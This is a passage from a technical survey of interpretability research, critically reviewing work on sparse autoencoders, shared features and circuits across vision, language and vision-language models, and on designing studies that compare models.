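Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested SAEs on three kinds of vision model. The most quantitative part covers image encoders: DINOv2, CLIP (which OpenAI trained to match images with captions) and ResNet, a convolutional network. The researchers trained SAEs on each encoder's summary of the image, then trained a linear classifier on either the original summary or the SAE features. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet and on four sets that show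 the same classes in a different style. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
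| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

The table gives little support for Olson and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of image. SAE features score higher in only 5 of the 12 comparisons outside ImageNet, and their average over the four new sets is lower for all three encoders. For DINOv2, the average falls from 67.6 to 66.7 per cent because the loss on art outweighs the gains elsewhere. The results do show that SAE features retain most of the information a classifier needs.

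The researchers also tested whether features correspond to broader categories in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. If feature $k$ fires on the set of classes $C_k$, and $L_k$ contains every ImageNet class in the narrowest category that includes them all, then

$$\mathrm{coverage}_k = \frac{|C_k|}{|L_k|}.$$

A feature that fires on three of four kinds of shark, and on nothing else, has a coverage of 0.75. Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original dimensions. A feature that fires on a single class automatically scores 1, but in layer 36 alone, 90 features perfectly covered a group of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. This is good evidence that the SAEs find some real categories, though only about one feature in a thousand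 scores above 0.99. A stricter baseline would be an SAE with a frozen random decoder, like those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models.

Olson and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion, which turns a written prompt into an image. Their SAE takes the encoded prompt as input, so its features represent text, although steering them changes the image. An image-text model compared images made with and without steering and gave each feature a label, such as "elderly" or "desert". To check the labels, the researchers used CLIP to compare steered images with prompts for 100 pairs of prompts and attributes. The average similarity was 0.228 to the prompt with the label added and 0.216 to the original prompt.

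The difference is statistically significant, but the test doesn't include the similarity between the *unsteered* images and the prompt with the label added. If adding "elderly" also raised that similarity by 0.012, steering would not explain the gain. Steering also lowered the images' similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large as the gain. The published pictures of steered images are illustrations, as is the part of the study on LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. The researchers saw many of the same features activate in LLaVA for both pictures and text about the same object, but they describe this as qualitative and preliminary.

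### One dictionary for several image encoders

Separate SAEs for DINOv2 and CLIP don't show whether the two encoders share features. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on three encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from images and captions) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Unlike a crosscoder, the universal SAE computes each feature's strength from one randomly chosen model $i$ at each training step, then uses it to rebuild the activations of every model $j$:

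$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^i_{\mathrm{in}}(h_i-b_i)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_j = W^j_{\mathrm{out}}z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert h_j-\hat{h}_j\rVert.$$

After training, researchers can compute a feature's strength from each model separately and check whether the models agree, which they can't do with a crosscoder's single shared strength. The dictionary had 6,144 features for the final layer. Activations from each encoder could partly reconstruct those of the others.

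The first measure of sharing was firing entropy. If $p_{ik}$ is the share of feature $k$'s firings that occur in model $i$, and there are $M$ models, the entropy is

$$\mathrm{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_{ik}\log p_{ik}.$$

More than 1,000 features scored at or near the maximum of 1, which means they fired equally or almost equally often in all three models, though not necessarily on the same patches. A feature that fires on 100 patches in each model scores 1 even if the models have none of those patches in common.

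The co-firing proportion is more informative. It is the share of a feature's firings in one model that occur on patches where the feature fires in all three. The proportion was above 0.5 for about the 100 most important features, but overall it was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the classifier and 0.34 for SigLIP. So even in a dictionary designed to be shared, most firings in each model had no match in at least one of the other two.

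Thasarathan and colleagues also found that features that co-fired more often were more important for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.89 among those that co-fired at least 1,000 times. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, because their measure of importance uses a feature's average strength over all patches. A feature that fires often tends to have both a higher average and more chances to co-fire.

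Only 23 to 38 per cent of the shared dictionary's features had a close match in an ordinary SAE trained on the same encoder. The researchers suggest that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But ordinary SAEs also differ between training runs, so comparing two trained on DINOv2 would show how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

Some features fired mainly in one model. The project page for *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* lists features for object geometry, depth and viewing direction in DINOv2, and for written text in SigLIP. Shared features could also look different in each model. The researchers generated an image for each encoder that strongly activated the same feature. Simple patterns such as curves were larger in DINOv2's images than in the others. For a feature that seemed to represent brown grass, some models' images also contained birds.

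### Circuits shared by two vision models

Two models can have the same features for ears and fur but use different ones to recognise a rabbit. To compare how models use their features, researchers need to follow them through several layers. A cross-layer transcoder does this by imitating the model's perceptrons instead of rebuilding its activations. According to Barez and colleagues, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the perceptron outputs of that layer and every later one. Leaving out offsets, the imitation of the perceptron at layer $\ell'$ is

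$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell\le \ell'} W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\ell\to\ell'}z_\ell,$$

where $z_\ell$ contains the strengths of features read at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\ell\to\ell'}$ contains the directions they write at layer $\ell'$. Replacing all the perceptrons with these outputs gives a replacement model, whose features researchers can trace from input to answer. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced this approach on an 18-layer language model, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applied it to individual vision transformers.

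Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), extended cross-layer transcoders to pairs of large vision models. They call the results Universal Circuits. The training rewards sparse features and outputs that match the original models'. For a class such as "rabbit", the comparison then works as follows:

1. They prune the features in model A to find its circuit for the class, $C_A$.
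2. They do the same in model B to find $C_B$.
3. They keep only the features in both circuits, $C_A\cap C_B$, and measure each model's classification accuracy again.

The intersection, typically a few hundred features per pair of models, kept 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. These percentages are relative to the full circuits, not the original models, so they exclude the accuracy already lost through replacement and pruning.

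Hundreds of other features, which the researchers call the complement, were in only one model's circuit. The researchers interpret the complement as showing differences in how much the models rely on a feature, not in whether they represent it. For example, both models might have a feature for grass, but only model A's rabbit circuit keeps it. Comparing features alone would miss this difference because the grass feature is in the dictionary that both models share.

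However, the split between intersection and complement depends on the pruning. A feature close to the cut-off could survive in A but not in B, even if it is almost equally important in both. When two features carry similar information, pruning could also keep one in A and the other in B. Pruning the same model's circuit on two samples of images would show how large the complement is when the model doesn't change. It would also help to compare the intersection's accuracy with that of the complement alone and equally large random parts of each circuit. If these also kept about 90 per cent, the intersection's high figure would mainly show that the circuits contain many redundant features.

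Transcoders can also compute an answer in fewer steps than the original model, because an early feature can write directly to late layers. A sparsity penalty encourages this. Two replacement models could therefore share a circuit even if the original models compute the answer differently.

The researchers also report an intervention that transferred a class from one model to another without gradient-based training in the second. This is more direct evidence that the second model can use the shared features, although the transfer doesn't show that it would have used them the same way on its own.

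### Comparing images with their captions

Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model by giving a photograph to one and its caption to the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and on different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that images and text both come from the same world, and that fewer representations will work as models learn to do more tasks. They accept that the kind of input can limit convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

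They compare models by asking which items each one treats as similar. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in the vision model, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ captions closest to caption $i$ in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score over $n$ pairs is

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

If image 1 has images 2, 5 and 9 as its nearest neighbours, and caption 1 has captions 2, 7 and 9, two of the three match, so the pair contributes 0.67. A score of 1 means all the neighbours match. If the neighbours were unrelated, the expected score for one pair of layers would be $k/(n-1)$.

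Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using images and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better had higher similarity scores with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which had learned from captions, scored higher than the other vision models, but their scores fell after further training on ImageNet classes. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

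*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared a broad set of models and concluded that vision and language models share a semantic structure that reflects fine distinctions in human judgements. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that most of the evidence for shared structure was observational and coarse, and that alignment is hardest where small differences in meaning matter.

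*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested this by increasing the number of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to a million while keeping $k$ at 10. More capable language models still had an advantage, but the trend was much weaker. Among 1,024 images, the closest neighbours of a rabbit photograph may be other small animals. Among a million, there may be hundreds of rabbits, so the models have to agree on which rabbits are most alike. The original trend may therefore mainly reflect agreement about broad categories.

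### Correcting the scores for chance

With 1,024 pairs and $k=10$, the expected score is about 0.01 if the two models' neighbours are unrelated. But researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which raises the score by chance, as it did when Wang, Ge and colleagues took each feature's best match. A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs of layers, and deeper models have more, so their scores can rise for this reason alone.

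*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this in comparing 12 language models with 17 vision transformers, a total of 204 pairs. The study shuffles the captions 500 times so that they no longer match their images, and each time takes the highest score over all layer pairs. The real score has to exceed the shuffled scores at the 5 per cent significance level, with a further correction for testing many pairs of models. Shuffling leaves each model's depth, width and internal distances unchanged, so these properties can't explain a score that passes.

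Passing the test doesn't show much about what the models share. Two models that only separated people from buildings could pass, because shuffling would destroy that agreement too. Comparisons with other models help show how large a score is. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that separately trained vision and language models can match each other better than vision-language models whose developers explicitly aligned the two modalities. But the separately trained pairs still scored well below pairs of models from the same modality. The study also found that more capable language models, including newer ones, still had higher scores as long as the captions were clean and informative.

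This doesn't contradict the weak trend among a million pairs, because one study varied the captions and the other varied the number of items. Poor captions could account for some of the weakening if many of the million captions don't describe their images well. Repeating the large test with clean captions would help separate the two effects.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision models better than language models 660 times its size. It also gives a proof that separately trained models can learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes that both modalities depict the same world, and that the items each model learns to treat as similar correspond to the same states of that world. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't train models in this way, which may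 be why language models align only partly with vision models.

### Why similar neighbours don't imply shared features

If two models gave the same inner product for every pair of items, their activations on those items would differ only by a rotation, and linear probes could read the same features from both. The nearest-neighbour score is much less demanding because it depends only on which ten items are closest, and the scores are well below 1.

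A vision model and a language model could have a high alignment score even though they represent different things. Suppose the vision model groups photographs by background and the language model groups captions by animal. If every fish in the test set is in water and every cow is on grass, both models will place fish near fish and cows near cows. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal the difference. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, that some of the reported alignment may come from spurious correlations, and calls for task-based analyses.

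The score can also miss features. Whether a photograph contains writing may barely affect its distance from other photographs, so photographs could have nearly the same neighbours in two models even if only one model represents writing. The score compares how items are arranged at a single layer of each model, so it can't show how either model produced that arrangement or whether later layers use it.

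A more direct test would be to match individual features by when they activate, as Wang, Ge and colleagues did for Pythia and Mamba, using paired images and captions instead of shared tokens. Shuffling the captions would provide a null baseline. The match would be coarser than for text, because a caption describes the whole image and doesn't show which word describes which patch. To test for a shared circuit, researchers would also have to intervene on the matched features in both models and check that the effects correspond.

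## Whether images and text share features in vision-language models

Comparisons like those behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis mostly pair separately trained models. A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so researchers can ask whether the same feature fires on a photograph of a dog and on the word "dog".

Vision-language models have two main designs. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, and each turns its whole input into one vector, called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of a photograph and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so any shared features have to appear in this joint space. LLaVA feeds an image encoder's output into a language model. A small network called a projector converts each image patch's vector into the format of a token vector, and the language model then processes patches and words in the same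 residual stream. Olson and colleagues saw preliminary signs of shared features in this second design.

### The modality gap

Even after training, CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the joint space. This separation is the modality gap. A common measure of it is the distance between the average embeddings,

$$\Delta = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \Big\rVert_2,$$

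where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption.

CLIP can still match a photograph to the right caption because all the captions are on the other side of the gap between image and text embeddings. If the right caption has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the photograph and the others have 0.15, CLIP picks the right one. An SAE's task is harder because it has to reconstruct the whole embedding, including the part that places it on the image side or the text side.

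### Features that fire for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The models produced these embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

Papadimitriou and colleagues first tested whether the features were stable by training five SAEs with different seeds on the same SigLIP2 embeddings. When they paired the 4,096 features of two SAEs one to one, the average cosine similarity was only 0.16. But it was 0.92 for the 512 features that accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation. Features with high energy, their term for average strength, represented common things such as "red" or "two women", while the unstable ones included "yaks".

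To measure how much a feature serves each modality, they defined the modality score,

$$\mathrm{MS}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{image}}[z_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{image}}[z_j]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{text}}[z_j]},$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is the feature's average strength on one kind of input. Suppose a feature's activations add up to 90 units over 100 images and 10 units over 100 captions. The averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is 0.9. If the 90 units came from 900 images instead, both averages would be 0.1 and the score would be 0.5. A score based on totals would be 0.9 in both cases, which would make a balanced feature look like an image feature.

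The score also shifts towards whichever side has larger activations, as the relative decoder norm does for two models. Papadimitriou and colleagues normalised the embeddings to avoid this. They also varied the SAEs' training data from five images per caption to five captions per image. More images produced more image features, but plots of the highest-energy features looked similar for every mixture.

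In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and single-modality features accounted for almost all the activation. The modality gap may explain part of this. A shared SAE has only one offset for images and captions, so it needs features that place an embedding on the right side of the gap. Those features would fire on nearly every image or nearly every caption, so they would have very high energy. The features whose directions perfectly separated images from text did generally have very high energy.

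Many other features, however, had directions that barely distinguished images from text. These features still fired mostly on one modality, which Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute to how the SAE selects features. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two strongest features for each input. On a photograph, the candidates are "photograph" at 5, "dog" at 3 and "grass" at 2, so the SAE keeps "dog". On a caption, they are "caption" at 5, "short sentence" at 4 and "dog" at 3, so the SAE drops "dog". The dog feature gets a modality score of 1 even though it is equally strong on both inputs.

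To find links between image features and text features, they defined a bridge score,

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\mathrm{image}}\,z_j^{\mathrm{text}}\big]\,\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

where the average is over matched images and captions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, had strong links to a group of related caption features. The first factor favours high-energy features, because two features that fire on almost everything will often fire together. Recomputing the scores with shuffled captions would show how much of each link depends on the content of the pair.

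### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, got a different result by changing how the SAE computes feature strengths. A standard SAE calculates them all at once from the embedding. Their version uses matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm that selects features one at a time:

1. It starts with the whole embedding (minus an offset) as the residual $r_0$.
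2. It picks the feature whose direction best fits the residual, $j_t = \arg\max_j d_j^\top r_{t-1}$.
3. It subtracts that feature's contribution, $r_t = r_{t-1} - (d_{j_t}^\top r_{t-1})\,d_{j_t}$.
4. It repeats the last two steps on what remains.

An example shows why this could matter. Let $u$ be the direction that separates images from captions and $p$ a direction at right angles to it, both of length one. A photograph of a dog has the embedding $4u+2p$, and its caption has $-4u+2p$. The dog feature's direction is slightly off from $p$, at $d = 0.5u+0.87p$. An encoder that takes the dot product with $d$ gets 3.7 for the photograph and −0.3 for the caption. It sets the negative value to zero, so the modality score is 1. Matching pursuit first removes $4u$ or $-4u$, using features for "image" and "caption". This leaves $2p$ in both cases, so the dog feature has a strength of 1.7 for each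 and a score of 0.5. A standard SAE could avoid the problem by learning encoder weights that ignore $u$, so the example shows only how a split can arise.

Using equal numbers of COCO images and captions, Costa and colleagues found that standard SAEs' modality scores again clustered at the extremes. With matching pursuit, the distribution was much flatter, with many scores in the middle. They show this for CLIP and report similar results for SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Their explanation, as in the example, is that removing modality-specific information first exposes what images and text have in common.

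The embeddings are the same whichever SAE is used, so a standard SAE's split features are weak evidence that the model keeps images and text apart. The flatter distribution is also weak evidence that the model shares features between them, because a feature that fires on photographs of dogs and on captions about the weather could score 0.5. Later steps of matching pursuit fit what earlier steps leave unexplained, which could also produce features that fire on both modalities without a common meaning.

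### One concept with two directions

Alternatively, the split may reflect a real difference in the embeddings. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They correlated the strengths of each image feature and each text feature over matched pairs, then measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions (1 minus their cosine similarity).

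Features that fired together more reliably tended to have closer directions, but even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 usually had clearly different directions. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball correlated at 0.67, and their directions were 0.42 apart. Because the directions differ, a shared SAE trained to reconstruct both accurately will use two features if it has enough capacity, which would produce the split between image and text features.

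Part of the distance may come from SAE training, since retrained SAEs also differ. But high-energy SigLIP2 features have a similarity of 0.92 across retrained SAEs, or a distance of only 0.08, which suggests that retraining alone doesn't explain a distance of 0.42. The directions may also differ because the two baseball features represent different concepts. The image feature might respond to grass and caps as well as to the game.

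Lee and colleagues also prove that if matched images and captions don't have identical embeddings, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that a photograph and its caption contain every concept with the same strength. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on grass but its caption mentions only the dog. If "dog" and "grass" have perpendicular directions $d$ and $g$ of length one, the embeddings are $d+g$ and $d$. Their cosine similarity is 0.71 even though "dog" has the same direction in both. The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the proof.

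Their artificial data doesn't settle the matter either, because it has no modality gap. They gave each concept the same direction in both modalities, and a shared SAE represented it well with one feature. But in their model, this also makes the embeddings of matched images and captions identical, whereas Costa and colleagues' explanation concerns shared directions together with a gap. Adding a constant offset between the two sets of artificial embeddings and training both kinds of SAE would test that explanation. If the standard SAE split the concepts and matching pursuit didn't, the fault would lie with the standard SAE.

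A useful control for real models would be to apply the same random rotation to all the text embeddings and train the SAEs again. The rotation preserves the structure within each modality but destroys any directions shared with images. If matching pursuit still produced many intermediate modality scores, those scores couldn't be evidence of sharing. A feature that passed this control should also fire on both an image and its own caption more often than on an image and a shuffled caption.

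Studying the embeddings' own dimensions, without an SAE, doesn't settle the question either way. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted a CLIP model's 1,024 output dimensions by a similar score. They describe most dimensions as cross-modal, but their results table lists only 44 as cross-modal, with 426 for images and 554 for text. Those counts can't come from their stated rule, which assigns a dimension to images or text if its score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. If that many scores were so far from the mean, and split this unevenly between the two sides, the standard deviation would have to be larger. Removing the 426 image dimensions also lowered image-classification accuracy only slightly more than removing 426 random ones, from 0.776 to 0.750 rather than 0.757.

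### Training features to agree

A researcher can also train an SAE to use the same features for matched images and captions. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026), Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli point out that a fully split dictionary has no active features in common even for a matched pair, which makes it useless for comparing images with text. Their remedy adds a penalty, which Lee and colleagues write as

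$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \sqrt{z_j(x)^2+z_j(y)^2}\Big],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a matched image and caption. If the concept has a strength of 1 in both, one shared feature costs $1.41\lambda$ and two separate features cost $2\lambda$.

Lee and colleagues worked out what this does to a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine similarity $\rho$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is small, the SAE keeps both directions. When $\lambda$ is above a threshold, the SAE replaces them with one direction halfway between and loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared length of each. For the baseball features, $\rho$ is 0.58 and the loss would be 21 per cent. If $\lambda$ is too large, neither input activates any feature.

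A strong enough penalty makes the features agree even if the model's directions don't, so their agreement isn't evidence of a shared direction. The increase in reconstruction error is more informative because it measures how much the penalty makes the SAE distort the embeddings.

Lee and colleagues propose training separate SAEs and matching their features afterwards, again by correlation over matched pairs. They compared the methods on CLIP with the same total number of SAE parameters. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO queries for which a correct match came first, and the last column is accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs from class names:

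| Method | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Unmatched SAEs fail because their features are in an arbitrary order. Matching the features improves retrieval without changing any direction, so images and text evidently have corresponding features that don't need to share a direction. The penalty also produced useful correspondences, since it raised accuracy on ImageNet, which wasn't in the SAEs' training data. Agreement after training can therefore count as evidence that features correspond, but not that they share a direction, if it carries over to new data and exceeds the agreement that the same procedure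 produces with shuffled pairs.

The comparison with the plain shared SAE isn't quite fair, because that SAE never uses the pairing between images and captions. Matching its image features with its text features in the same way would show whether separate training adds anything.

Lee and colleagues also tested the matches by intervention. For each of 80 kinds of object, they found the text feature most associated with it and added the direction of the matched image feature to the embeddings of 100 images without the object. They then retrieved the test images nearest to the changed embeddings. Their method was better than the alternatives at retrieving images that contained the object. The test is fairly close to ordinary use, because CLIP's embeddings are its final output and people use them for this kind of search.

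### Shared features inside language models

Results from CLIP-style models may not apply to models like LLaVA, which Lee and colleagues leave for future work. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in which image patches and words pass through the same layers. Ordinary SAE features often fired on scattered patches, such as those covering a bench and some of the grass around it. Liao, Yang and Wei therefore grouped patches into regions by attention and position, and added two penalties to SAE training. One discourages a feature from firing in several regions, and the other encourages the patches in a region to use the same few features.

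At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The penalties partly train for this overlap, because the regions came from the same grouping method. The effect on text is less circular because the penalties apply only to image patches.

To measure agreement between modalities, one model described the active image patches, and a language model summarised the image and text examples separately and judged whether the two summaries were consistent. The table gives percentages for the standard SAE and then the structured one. The first row is the share of describable features that had both an image and a text summary, and multiplying the first two rows gives the third:

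| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with both summaries | 77.2 → 72.1 | 77.0 → 48.2 | 68.1 → 40.4 | 65.6 → 54.9 |
| Share of these judged consistent | 29.4 → 33.7 | 32.7 → 36.6 | 32.2 → 34.8 | 30.8 → 31.9 |
| Consistent features, share of all | 22.7 → 24.3 | 25.2 → 17.6 | 21.9 → 14.1 | 20.2 → 17.5 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the second row, which rises at every layer, but the share of all features with consistent meanings falls at three of the four layers. The structured SAE may mostly have turned inconsistent two-modality features into image features, which would raise the consistency rate without creating any new agreement between images and text. A feature that fires on both modalities doesn't necessarily have the same meaning in each, since one fired on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire".

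These results are based on descriptions, and such counts depend heavily on the criterion. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examined 5,000 features of an SAE for LLaVA-NeXT-8B and classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. A feature counted as multimodal if its image description and text description had a similarity of at least 0.8 according to two other models. A threshold of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal features, and a threshold of 0.9 only 23.

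Multimodal features make up less than 5 per cent of the classified features in LLaVA-NeXT, and consistent features make up 20 to 25 per cent in Qwen with a standard SAE, but we can't conclude that Qwen shares more features between images and text. Lanza and colleagues showed the describing model the question and answer along with the image patches, and the image along with the text, so the descriptions could agree because of this extra context. They also forced three features, one of each type, to about 20 times a typical strength while LLaVA told a story. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, but three examples can't establish a general difference.

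### The same task in images and in text

A model that uses the same features for images and text may still process them with different circuits. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares the circuits that vision-language models use for the same tasks in images and in text. On average, the text circuits contained 7 per cent of the model's components and the image circuits 15 per cent. The image circuits were larger because the study counts components separately at each position, and images take up more positions. At the positions that hold the image or text data, the circuits had almost nothing in common. Some components at other positions mattered for both, but the study concludes that the circuits are relatively disjoint.

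The study measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is limited by the difference in size between the circuits. If a text circuit with 7 per cent of the components lay entirely inside an image circuit with 15 per cent, the score would be only 0.47. The study compares its scores with those of random circuits of matching size, which would be about 0.05 here, but the upper limit matters too. The lack of overlap at data positions is also unsurprising, because no single patch corresponds to a particular word. Different components can also perform the same function, as Tigges and colleagues found when attention heads changed roles during Pythia's training.

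The choice of corruption can also create differences. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts activation patching to four model families by adding strong random noise to all the image tokens. Text experiments usually change only a name or a number. The noise removes everything about the image, including whether it shows a room or a street, so the circuit found may include components that process images in general. Replacing the image with one that differs in a single object would be closer to the text experiments. The families also need different patching procedures, because LLaVA uses a projector while Llama-3.2-Vision reads images through separate cross-attention layers.

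Presenting the same fact as an image and as a sentence doesn't make the two tasks equally difficult. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) pairs images that contradict common knowledge with sentences stating the same fact. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 33.6 percentage points higher with the sentences than with the images, and with steering the gap was 15.6 points. The paper doesn't treat this as a fair comparison, because the sentence states the answer, whereas the model has to work it out from the image. A circuit for the image task may therefore include extra steps for recognising what the image shows.

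Comparisons between parts of a model can also mislead. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), copying early text representations into the last three layers of Qwen2-VL-2B's language model made its output collapse, while copying early image representations into the image encoder's last layer helped slightly. The paper describes this as an asymmetry between modalities, but the interventions were in different networks, so the result could equally reflect a difference between the encoder and the language model.

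Interventions on features give more direct evidence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suppressed a model's visual features for Mars and activated its visual features for Earth. Later features and the answer changed to ones about Earth. This shows that the features affect the answer, but both sets came from images. Inserting Earth features taken from a written sentence while the model processes an image of Mars would test whether the two modalities share them.

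*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) comes closer by intervening on a vision-language direction while models reason without images. In nine model configurations, this harmed performance more on tasks involving spatial imagery than on tasks involving symbol manipulation. The most sensitive layers were usually near the point where image information enters the language model, around layers 3 to 8 in Qwen3-VL and 21 to 28 in Janus-Pro. This counts against the intervention simply causing general damage. However, the nine configurations are those in which the direction had an effect, and the paper analyses a tenth, Chameleon-30B, separately.

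## Designing a study that covers several models

Whether a result from Pythia or LLaVA holds for other models depends largely on choices researchers make before they collect data. The first is whether to test a method, test a finding or check that a score can be compared across models. To test a method, they can run it on a new kind of model in which they already know part of the answer, as MIB does with its artificial indirect-object circuit. To test a finding, they need a definition of it that applies to both models, and to compare scores they need baselines on each model.

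Researchers have to say which models a claim covers. Trott describes a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A claim about the Pythia-160M recipe covers models trained from different initial parameters. A claim about transformers also covers different training data and many different designs, so it needs a much broader sample. *FlyHack* (2026) shows how narrow a claim may have to be. It tests explanations of a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow the fly's real wiring. Circuits that met the same criterion varied between separately trained copies, so the paper recommends that a claim state the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained copy for which it holds.

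### Separating architecture from everything else

Released models usually differ in architecture, data, tokenizer, size and post-training all at once. If one model has a circuit and another doesn't, any of these could be the reason.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, repeating each search on resampled prompts. The circuits were less stable in Llama than in GPT-2, from which they infer that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. But Llama also has different training data, a different tokenizer and a different design, any of which could also explain the result. The two Llama models differ only in post-training, and their circuits were about equally stable. This is much better evidence that instruction tuning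 has little effect on stability than the GPT-2 comparison is for an effect of capability.

Researchers have roughly four designs to choose from:

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, one run each | A difference between two particular networks | Whether a new seed would remove it | At most two training runs |
| Matched pair, several seeds | The effect of one factor under one recipe | Whether it holds for other data or sizes | Two runs per seed |
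| Crossed design | Each factor's effect, and whether it depends on the others | Anything outside the chosen combinations | Multiplies with every factor |
| Sample of released models | How common a finding is among such models | Which factor causes it | Analysis only |

Wang, Ge and colleagues had a good matched pair in Pythia and Mamba, but only one Mamba run. A crossed design trains every combination of the factors. With two architectures and two data sets, the interaction is

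$$I = (Y_{\text{Mamba, code}} - Y_{\text{transformer, code}}) - (Y_{\text{Mamba, English}} - Y_{\text{transformer, English}}),$$

where $Y$ is the average score for each combination. Suppose Mamba scores 0.04 lower than the transformer on English but the same on code. Then $I$ is 0.04, and a researcher who had trained only on English would have mistaken an effect of that combination for a general effect of architecture. The drawback is cost, since three factors with two options each and ten seeds require 80 training runs.

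### Counting training runs

A study can include 10,000 prompts and 300,000 features and still cover only two networks. More prompts give a more precise description of those two networks, but no information about how a third would turn out. If a score varies between training runs with variance $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{run}}$ and between prompts with variance $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{prompt}}$, the average over $R$ runs with $n$ new prompts each has variance

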